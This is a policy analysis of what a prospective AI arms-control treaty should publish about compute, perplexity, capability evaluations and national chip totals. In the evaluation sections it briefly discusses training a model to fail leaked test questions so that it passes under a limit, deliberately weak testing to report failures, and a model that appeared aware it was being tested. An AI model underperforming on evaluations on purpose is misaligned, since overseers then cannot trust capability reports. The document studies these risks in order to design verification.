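The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already splits information about general-purpose AI models between regulators and the public. Developers must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, or to national authorities. Under Annex XI of the Act, the documentation must include the compute used in training, the training time, the number of parameters and the energy consumed. Officials can use this information to apply both formulas and check whether the developer's figures agree. The Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential.

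Companies that build products on a model are entitled to a shorter file, described in Annex XII. The file gives the number of parameters but not the compute. The public gets a summary of the training content. The AI Office's template for this summary has three very wide bands for the amount of text, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting confidential business information. Officials therefore receive the exact compute figure, while the public learns from the list that the model is classified as posing systemic risk.

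A model's presence on such a list is only rough evidence of the compute used to train it, because the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it is not a systemic risk. For an arms control treaty, it would be better to publish the fact that a run crossed the threshold separately from any judgment about how dangerous the model is.

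The European system also relies on developers to report truthfully, often after the work has begun. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would see the code before a run started and could compare the declared compute with the chip register.

### How much detail should governments publish?

Developers currently disclose different amounts of information about training compute. DeepSeek disclosed its chip-hours and dataset size, while Anthropic gave one upper limit for most of its models from one year. Scher and colleagues could find confident compute estimates for only some notable models because too little data was public. A treaty could set a common minimum for disclosure, such as whether a run crossed a compute threshold, which order-of-magnitude range it fell in, or the exact figure.

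| What is public about a run | Verification value | Public reassurance | Targeting risk | Proliferation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it crossed a threshold | Low | Moderate | Low, but higher during the run | Very low |
| Its compute to within a factor of ten | Low to moderate | Moderate | Low, but higher during the run | Low |
| Its exact compute | Moderate | Slightly more than a band | Low to moderate, but high during the run | Low alone, moderate alongside capability scores |

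Publishing a band instead of an exact compute figure would hide much of what outsiders could infer about the size of the cluster. If they knew that a run took three to four months at 40 percent utilization, they could estimate from an exact figure of 10²⁶ FLOP that the cluster had between 24,000 and 32,000 chips. With a band from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, their estimate would range from 2,400 to 32,000.

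The band would still expose some false declarations. Suppose a company has told investors that it spent four months training a model on 100,000 chips, and its government puts the run between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, those chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, so analysts could ask what the chips were used for the rest of the time. An exact figure would add little to that check. But neither a band nor an exact figure would reveal a run that the government had left out altogether, and the public cannot find one by comparing declared runs with a country's total stock of chips, since many chips are used to serve customers.

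Targeting risk depends mostly on timing. Publishing a run's size and start date while it is under way could help a saboteur identify which data center is hosting it, which open-source trackers often cannot do. After the run ends, a saboteur has no training to interrupt, although the finished model may still be worth stealing. Governments could therefore copy START's three-month delay. The delay should start when the run ends, because a developer may never release the model. 机器之心 reported that in late 2026 Anthropic had three unreleased models from August, September and November, and that the last scored well above its best public model on the company's own capability index.

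These ratings support publishing the compute band for each large run three months after it ends, under the developer's name. The exact compute, dates and site could stay in the confidential tier, with the code and data under the supervised access the draft already provides. Small runs need no public entry, because the draft's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP is so low that a list of every reported run would be long and would expose many small developers.

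### Why compute is becoming a weaker proxy

Publishing training compute reassures people only as long as more compute means a more capable model, and that relationship has weakened. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before. The acceleration began in April 2024, around the time leading developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

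In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) speaks for Anthropic as its chief science officer. According to 机器之心's report of his account, algorithmic progress has been so rapid that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. The developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments and for generating data.

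This is a problem for rules that already rely on compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define frontier models. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, the level in the European law. A published statement that no run had crossed 10²⁶ would therefore be poor evidence that nobody had built a more dangerous model. The draft's ban at 10²⁴ leaves more margin, and its restrictions on research are meant to slow the improvements in methods that would reduce that margin.

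### Perplexity as an alternative

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, proposed a different yardstick in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, its average loss over n tokens is

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

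and its perplexity is eᴸ. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers would adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Unlike compute, perplexity reflects better methods, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, and acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the independent evaluator METR, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

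The public could read this as a sign that AI research is speeding up. gw's less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The loss figures alone cannot show which explanation is right. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that measures of capability did not accelerate as much.

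Kaplan responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, along with three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives these figures for four OpenAI models, with capability measured on Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
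| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Second, a developer could easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing how it adjusts the learning rate at the end of pretraining. This need not make the product worse, because customers do not pay for low loss. Compute is harder to understate, because a false figure would have to match the chip register and the site's power records.

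Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the larger ones misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This evidence is preliminary, since the largest model also seemed the most aware that it was being tested. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models.

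Scores are also hard to compare across developers because they depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI measured its loss on its own codebase and Anthropic used different data, so Claude Fable 5.2's lower score (0.237, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra) does not show that it predicts text better. Mowshowitz still thinks the figures are useful, because the trend within one company's models matters most at first.

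Under a treaty, the technical body could test every model on the same text. It would have to keep the text secret, since a developer who knew it could make a model predict that text badly without weakening the model elsewhere. The draft entitles the body to copies of models from the training runs it monitors, so it could run the test itself. The results could stay confidential while governments published only how far each developer's loss had fallen since its previous model. Competitors would learn less from that than from the full curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have already released.

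## Should the results of capability evaluations be public?

Capability evaluations directly test what governments most want to know about a model, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a power company's network. Compute and perplexity are only proxies for this. But evaluations fit START's system of declarations less well than data centers, chips or compute do, because START's parties mostly declared things they could count. Two inspectors who count the warheads on one missile should get the same number, while two teams that test one model may get very different scores even if neither makes a mistake.

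### Why honest testers disagree

A score depends on the test, the version of the model and how hard the testers try to draw out the ability. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether three OpenAI models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A declaration based on GPT-5.6 Sol would have been badly out of date once OpenAI had the newer models. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not apply to the versions the public uses.

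Effort matters most when a model usually fails. If it succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds on 5 percent of independent attempts has a 5 percent chance of at least one success in one attempt, 40 percent in ten and 92 percent in fifty. A team that stops after one attempt will probably report that the model can't do the task, while a team with the budget for fifty will probably report that it can. Better tools and instructions may also raise the success rate per attempt. A failure is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, although a success is good evidence that it has it. A state whose treaty limits what its models can do has a motive to report failures, and it can produce them without lying by putting little effort into the tests.

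The choice of analysis adds further uncertainty to evaluation results. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) states that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

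An evaluation score needs interpretation even when everyone accepts it. Baker and colleagues point out that if inspectors confirmed that a model scored below a treaty's limit, someone would still have to work out whether models below that limit are safe enough.

### The telemetry precedent

In the nuclear treaties, the nearest equivalent to evaluation results is telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. It helps the other side estimate how well the missile performs, including how much it can carry. START required both countries to broadcast the telemetry from nearly all their missile tests without encryption and to hand over recordings.

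New START required much less. Article IX of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* provides for exchanging telemetry only "by mutual agreement" and "on a parity basis", and leaves the amount to the two governments. The ceiling was five launches a year, and the article sets no minimum, so they could comply while exchanging very little. Neither could publish the other's telemetry without consent, and the same rule covered other exchanged data.

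The United States and Russia could accept a weak rule on exchanging telemetry because New START limited the numbers of missiles, bombers and warheads, which inspectors could check without it. An AI treaty that limited what models can do would depend on test results, so it could not let the exchange of those results depend on the parties' goodwill each year.

Parity would also be harder to achieve. Suppose the United States and China each handed over the results for three models. The leader would give away more, because the country that was behind would learn what the next generation can do, while the leader would learn about abilities its own models already had. Negotiators would also have to decide who picks the models, since a government picking its own could choose three unremarkable ones. It would be safer to require results for each country's most capable models, including unreleased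 ones.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily tested each other's models and published their findings. OpenAI tested two Claude models and Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated abuse. Rivals can evidently publish results that embarrass either side. However, Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) notes that the companies tested models that were already public, so neither had to reveal an unreleased one.

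### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation contains at least six kinds of information, and different people need each of them:

- The fact that someone tested a given model on a given date. Anyone checking whether a state has met its testing duties needs this. Publishing it costs little, although an entry for an unreleased model tells competitors and thieves that the model exists.
- The risk level, which is a judgment based on the results. Hospitals, banks and other governments need it to decide how urgently to prepare. It may also draw thieves to the model or spur rivals on.
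- The score. The other parties need it to see how close a model is to a limit and how quickly the gap is closing. Competitors could use it to decide whose methods are worth stealing.
- The method, including the number of attempts, the tools, the budget and whether safeguards were on. Nobody can interpret the score without it. A summary is fairly harmless, but full instructions could help others draw out the same dangerous ability.
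- The test questions. Only the testers, and whoever checks their work, need these.
- The model's outputs. Inspectors need at least a sample to confirm that the score is right. In some fields a correct output is dangerous in itself.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It planned to release the model broadly but limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Publishing the one-word risk level was enough to warn other companies without giving attackers instructions.

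A published level can mislead when the result is close to a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but judged that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two. A treaty could require governments to publish each level with its range of uncertainty.

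Publishing a score without its method can also mislead readers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complains that Anthropic seemed to claim a fourfold productivity gain but released virtually nothing about the survey behind it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the survey results gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions, and that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

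### Why test questions must stay secret

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. Once a test is online, its questions may end up in the training data, and a correct answer may then show only that the model has seen the question before. This problem affects harmless tests, such as arithmetic, as much as tests of weapons knowledge.

Companies usually want high scores, but a treaty that restricted dangerous models would give them a reason to want low ones. Suppose a test has 200 questions, a model can honestly answer 40 percent of them, and the developer has obtained 50. By training the model on those 50 answers, the developer could raise the score to

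(50 + 0.4 × 150) / 200 = 55 percent

By training it to fail the same 50, the developer could lower the score to

(0 + 0.4 × 150) / 200 = 30 percent

If the limit were 35 percent, a leak of a quarter of the test would let a prohibited model pass. The questions therefore have to stay secret from both the public and the state under test, unlike anything in START's database. Testers could publish harmless questions after replacing them, so that independent experts could judge the test's quality.

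Dangerous outputs need secrecy for a different reason. If testers ask a model how to make a pathogen more harmful, a high score means that the transcripts contain correct answers, which would help an attacker even without access to the model. A record of the model breaking into a test system would also help attackers if real systems have the same flaw. Testers could safely release the model's failed attempts, but they would have to withhold the outputs that justify a high danger rating.

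Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other works against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Anthropic could be fairly open about them in July 2026 because neither affected any production system.

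### Partial disclosure in 2026

Five months later, Anthropic and OpenAI had findings that did affect systems in use. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On December 5 they announced the weaknesses in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, but said that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards and that both companies would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. A bank's security staff could switch to the same standards without knowing what the weakness was.

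The vagueness about the encryption flaws caused confusion. On December 2, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice called the flaws a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive data. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. The companies did not disclose whether the flaws affected the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures, so its owners had to guess. On December 5, Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then fell back by mid-afternoon.

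The AI Security Institute was more open about Zero Energy, publishing a technical report with the results on December 1. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute also explained why the result might overstate the danger to a real company. Besides the missing safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the result to tell organizations to reassess their resilience immediately.

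Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of what it shows.

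In November 2026, The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework. If the US told China that an American model had passed its tests, China would not know which dangers the testers had looked for.

### What would convince a rival government?

It is much easier to prove that a model can do something than that it cannot. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because the discoverer can send the code to anyone to check that it recovers keys. A subtler result, such as a faster attack on AES, is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof helps, but human experts often still have to check that it proves the right statement.

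The most convincing proof of a weakness in systems that people rely on would be a working attack, which could also be used to cause harm. The United States could share such evidence with a close ally. The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, had confirmed that the cryptographic discovery was new and valid. The United States would be very unlikely to give China the same briefing, so a treaty should not require parties to exchange working attacks, even confidentially.

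Under a treaty that limited capabilities, the usual claim would be that a model lacks a dangerous ability. No single demonstration can prove this. Before believing it, a rival would want at least the following:

- evidence that the tested model is the one the developer trained, and not a weaker substitute
- the test conditions, including tools, safeguards, number of attempts and computing budget
- a chance to use its own secret questions, with enough time and attempts to make a failure meaningful
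- the outputs, or a grading process that it trusts

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and ten business days to test the model with its reasoning visible (METR 2026). METR still called its assessment preliminary, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. A rival government would probably want more access and would not let the other side edit its findings.

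In a model test, the host would also want to protect the model, and the inspectors would want to protect their questions. In a warhead inspection, by contrast, the host hides the weapon's design and the inspectors have little to hide. The jointly secured computing clusters that Baker and colleagues propose could protect both the model and the questions. A model may answer the same question differently when inspectors rerun it, which complicates testing, but Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation.

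Aarne and Petrie propose building part of the checking into AI chips, where a separate processor could certify what each chip had done. If two blocs did not trust each other's hardware, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different results. The blocs would still need a tamper-proof enclosure that both trusted. Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial security designs to have important limitations for this purpose, so early inspectors would probably have to work on site, using their own questions while the host's staff watched.

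### Does publishing a danger level do more good than harm?

A published danger level gives people time to prepare, as the British warning after Zero Energy shows. It can also reveal a trend outsiders would otherwise miss. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could attribute the recent gains to a single jump. Adding the unreleased models made it much harder to deny that progress had sped up. Mowshowitz writes that METR's findings led many people to expect faster progress, and suggests that Congress should demand the full report. If a treaty covered only released models, other governments might learn of an acceleration months late.

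The same publication could start a race. Anthropic's redactions hid how it had sped up its research, but competitors still learned that a leading company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR also tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. A company or government that had doubted whether using AI to speed up research was worth the money now has a reason to invest. Nobody has measured this effect, and competitors with similar models may have noticed the gains themselves.

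Public results also inform attackers. After December 5, every intelligence agency knew that AI could find weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and knew not to look for the same weaknesses in the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI anticipated this objection and said that early discovery gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

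The case for immediate publication is convincing for cryptography, where defenders can switch to a safer standard, but weaker for biology. If a government announced that a model could help design a pathogen, hospitals would have no equivalent fix, and new vaccines or better screening of DNA orders would take time. The case therefore depends on whether people can act on the warning. Where they cannot, governments could first tell the technical body and the agencies that would have to respond, and publish the capability level once the developer has restricted access to the model.

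| What is public | Verification value | Public reassurance | Targeting risk | Proliferation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Low | Low to moderate | Low, higher for unreleased models | Very low |
| Risk level, with its uncertainty | Low to moderate | High if outsiders trust the tester | Moderate for unreleased models | Low to moderate |
| Exact score | Moderate with the method, low without it | Slightly more than the level | Moderate for unreleased models | Moderate |
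| Summary of the method | Moderate | Moderate | Very low | Low |
| Full method | Moderate to high for specialists | Little more than the summary | Low | Moderate to high in dangerous fields |
| Questions still in use | Negative, because they spoil the test | Low | None | Low to high, depending on the subject |
| Dangerous outputs | High for specialists | Low | High if they reveal flaws in real systems | Very high |

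These ratings favor making public that each released model was tested, along with the tester's name, the risk level and a summary of the conditions. Exact scores in dangerous fields, full methods and the results for unreleased models could go into the confidential tier. But if an unreleased model came close to a limit, the parties would need a way to warn the public without naming it.

Test questions still in use and dangerous outputs should not go into a shared database. Each inspecting team could keep its own questions, and inspectors could check a sample of the outputs at the test site without taking copies. For the most dangerous outputs, such as a working attack on current cryptography, even seeing a sample would reveal too much to a rival, so the parties would have to accept a grade from a machine they both trust.

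## Should national compute totals be public, and what could be worked out from them?

The closest AI equivalent to New START's public aggregates is a national compute total, a single figure for the capacity of all the AI chips in a country. It looks much safer to publish than a risk level or a list of sites, since it doesn't identify any model, company or building. But chips are harder to add up than warheads, so governments would first have to agree on what to count. Readers may also be able to infer which site caused a change in the total.

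### What should count towards the total?

To state a total in H100-equivalents, governments would have to agree on how to measure a chip's speed. Epoch AI uses the top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and warns that this does not perfectly reflect real performance. The choice of number format can change the total. Suppose a chip matches an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but gets no faster at 8 bits, where an H100 roughly doubles its speed. A million of these chips would count as 1,000,000 H100-equivalents under a 16-bit rule and about 500,000 under an 8-bit one.

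Negotiators would also have to define an AI chip. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen described by Dongarra (2026), has no AI accelerators, only custom general-purpose processors with fast memory in the same package. A rule that listed eligible products would leave it out, while one based on speed would include it along with many ordinary scientific computers.

The biggest differences may come from chips that companies keep abroad. Here are two totals for an imaginary country that hosts many foreign data centers:

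| H100-equivalents | Counted by owner | Counted by host |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic companies' chips at home | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Domestic companies' chips abroad | 100,000 | 0 |
| Foreign companies' chips in the country | 0 | 500,000 |
| Total | 400,000 | 800,000 |

A national total can count chips by owner or by host country, and both rules are defensible. Counting by owner shows who controls the hardware, and counting by host shows how much of it the government could inspect or switch off. If countries used different rules, a world total would count some chips twice and miss others.

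Countries could also count chips by user. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could use 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, though other companies own much of that hardware. Counting by user would add the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia to China's total. But a data center can change customers overnight, so inspectors would struggle to check the figure. Counting by host country suits a treaty best, because the total is the sum of the chips at the sites on that country's register.

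Idle chips should count, since otherwise a government could lower its total by switching some off before the reporting date. Whether to count military chips is a harder question. Leaving them out would let a government shrink its total by reclassifying a data center as military. Including them in a single figure would not directly reveal how many there are, but a reader with a good estimate of the civilian chips could subtract it from the total.

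### Thirty years of plutonium totals

Nine countries have already dealt with the question of owners and hosts in reporting their civilian plutonium. They send the IAEA yearly statements of their holdings, which it publishes in the document series INFCIRC/549. Japan's earliest statement in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* covers the end of 1996.

At the end of 2024, the United Kingdom owned 116.8 tonnes of separated plutonium but held 140.9, because it was storing 24.1 tonnes for other countries, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). Japan owned 44.4 tonnes, of which only 8.6 were in Japan. Adding Japan's 44.4 tonnes to the British and French holdings would count 35.8 tonnes twice.

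Reporting both figures also makes it possible to check one country's declaration against another's. Japan reported that 21.713 tonnes of its plutonium were in the United Kingdom and 14.079 tonnes in France, and the British and French figures for Japanese material match to the kilogram. The three governments may have used the same company accounts, so the match is better evidence of consistent bookkeeping than of how much plutonium is in storage. Still, a host that wanted to hide foreign-owned chips would need the owner's government to leave them out of its declaration too.

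The United States and Russia define "civilian" material differently. Most of the 49.4 tonnes in the American statement is believed to be in weapon components. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) explains that Russia's 66.1 tonnes leave out 40 tonnes that it promised not to use in weapons under two agreements with the United States. Countries could also differ over which chips to include in a "civilian" total.

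Some governments have also failed to report their civilian plutonium. China's last statement gave a stock of 40.9 kilograms at the end of 2016, and by March 2026 it had submitted none of the next eight. The United States skipped its statement for 2023, though its next one included some of the missing figures. Publication can be slow even when a government reports on time. The United Kingdom submitted its 2023 statement in September 2024, but the IAEA did not post it online until June 2025, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023* (2025).

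The plutonium statements are voluntary, so outsiders can see that China has stopped making them but can't call it a breach. An AI treaty could require each country to publish its compute total on a fixed date every year.

### National compute figures in 2026

China publishes official totals for what it calls intelligent computing, which mostly means AI. They are in EFLOPS, or billions of billions of operations per second:

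| Date | Official capacity (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 |
| End of July 2026 | about 2,450 |
| Target for 2030 | 9,800 |

The 2024 figure comes from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), the 2025 figure from CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and the March figure from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* gives the last three figures. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) gives the March figure in 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so one EFLOPS is roughly 1,000 H100s, and China's July total is about 2.45 million H100s.

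The series shows how a change in counting rules can look like growth. The official figure rose almost eighteenfold between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. The June 2026 figure was up 177 percent on the year, which implies about 790 EFLOPS in June 2025. Capacity would therefore have grown almost ninefold in the first half of 2025, then less than threefold in the next twelve months. The ministry probably changed its measure, perhaps from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which AI chips perform many times faster.

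The United States does not publish a single national figure for AI computing, mostly because private companies own the infrastructure, according to The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). Researchers fill the gap with estimates. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's performance in clusters of GPUs (the most common type of AI chip) and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, estimated from financial reports and analysts' figures. Stanford University's HAI institute (2026) puts the total at 17.1 million.

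These estimates allow a rough check on China's official total. Fifteen percent of 15 to 17.1 million is about 2.3 to 2.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents make up roughly a third of China's capacity, which implies a total of about 2 million. The official figure for the end of 2025 converts to about 1.6 million. The methods and dates differ, and the official count may omit smuggled chips, but all the results are within a factor of about 1.6 of each other. Foreign analysts would therefore learn little about the country's overall scale from an exact Chinese total. The same share-based method gives about 11 to 13 million for the United States.

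### Europe's database of data centers

The European Union already collects data on individual data centers and publishes only totals and averages. Under a regulation the European Commission adopted in March 2024, operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power must report each site's name, owner, location, installed power, energy and water use, server capacity and data traffic. The Commission can see every entry, and each member state can see those for its own territory.

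The public gets the number of data centers in each EU country and in the EU as a whole, their distribution across five size bands, their total installed power, energy use and water use, and several average efficiency ratios. The top size band starts at 10 MW, so a 12 MW site and a 900 MW campus would be in the same band.

The EU's data center totals are far from complete. The European Commission put electricity use at 20.7 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*). But only 36 percent of eligible data centers, about 770, had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered only 80 percent of their data accurate and reliable (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026, *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*). If more operators report next year, the total will rise even if nobody adds capacity. A national AI compute total would need the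 same caveat, so governments should publish the share of known sites it covers.

The secrecy of the site data has caused a legal dispute. In its first draft, in December 2023, the Commission said only that it would publish the data in aggregated form. Microsoft and the industry association DigitalEurope then proposed identical text making all information on individual data centers confidential. The final regulation included it almost word for word, according to Schmidt and Joyner. DigitalEurope (2024) also wanted the authorities to erase the data within two years, to prevent leaks of business secrets. The Commission denied copying the text verbatim and said that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal, according to AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026).

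Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate the EU's transparency rules, in particular the Aarhus Convention, which gives the public a right to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion, argued that officials should decide case by case which data to protect. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) reported in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to scrap the clause. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint under the convention in September, and the convention's compliance committee was due to rule in November on whether to admit it.

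According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission argues internally that operators might stop reporting if it published data on each site. But most operators have not reported even with the confidentiality clause in force. The Uptime Institute found that many operators withheld some or all of the data because they considered it confidential. Publication might have reduced reporting further, but a promise of secrecy was not enough to secure it.

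The Commission plans to publish a label for each site from August 2027, with grades from A to G for energy and water efficiency. Data centers that support defense and civil protection will be exempt, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) objects that efficiency ratios hide how much each site uses. For example, a 5 MW site and a 500 MW site could both get an A.

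Journalists have meanwhile made their own estimates. On December 3, 2026, *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) presented a public database of about 2,900 active and planned data centers in 32 countries. The journalists and their partners used planning documents, satellite images, operators' statements and commercial sources. The confidentiality clause has therefore kept exact figures from the public without hiding the sites. An AI treaty that made all site data confidential would probably lead to similar disputes in Europe, and wouldn't stop outsiders from making estimates.

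### How a total exposes a single site

Suppose a country's published total rises from 2,000,000 to 2,300,000 H100-equivalents in a year when one large new campus opens. Analysts who follow the country's smaller data centers put all other growth at 50,000, give or take 20,000. The new campus must then hold

(2,300,000 − 2,000,000) − (50,000 ± 20,000) = 250,000 ± 20,000

This is much more precise than a satellite estimate. If analysts knew the campus's power only to within a factor of 1.4, their range would run from about 180,000 to 350,000 H100-equivalents.

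Combining the two methods can also indicate how efficient a campus's chips are. At the 1.3 kilowatts per H100 implied by Scher and colleagues' estimates, 250,000 H100s would need about 325 MW. If the cooling equipment suggests only 215 MW, the campus probably has newer, more efficient chips.

Subtracting one total from the next can also mislead. From March to June 2026, China's official total grew by about 100 EFLOPS a month, and in July it rose by about 265. The jump may reflect a different way of counting, because the June figure came from the industry ministry and the July figure from the National Data Administration. A reader who missed the change of source might conclude that a campus equivalent to some 165,000 H100s had opened. Retired chips would cause the opposite error by hiding part of the growth.

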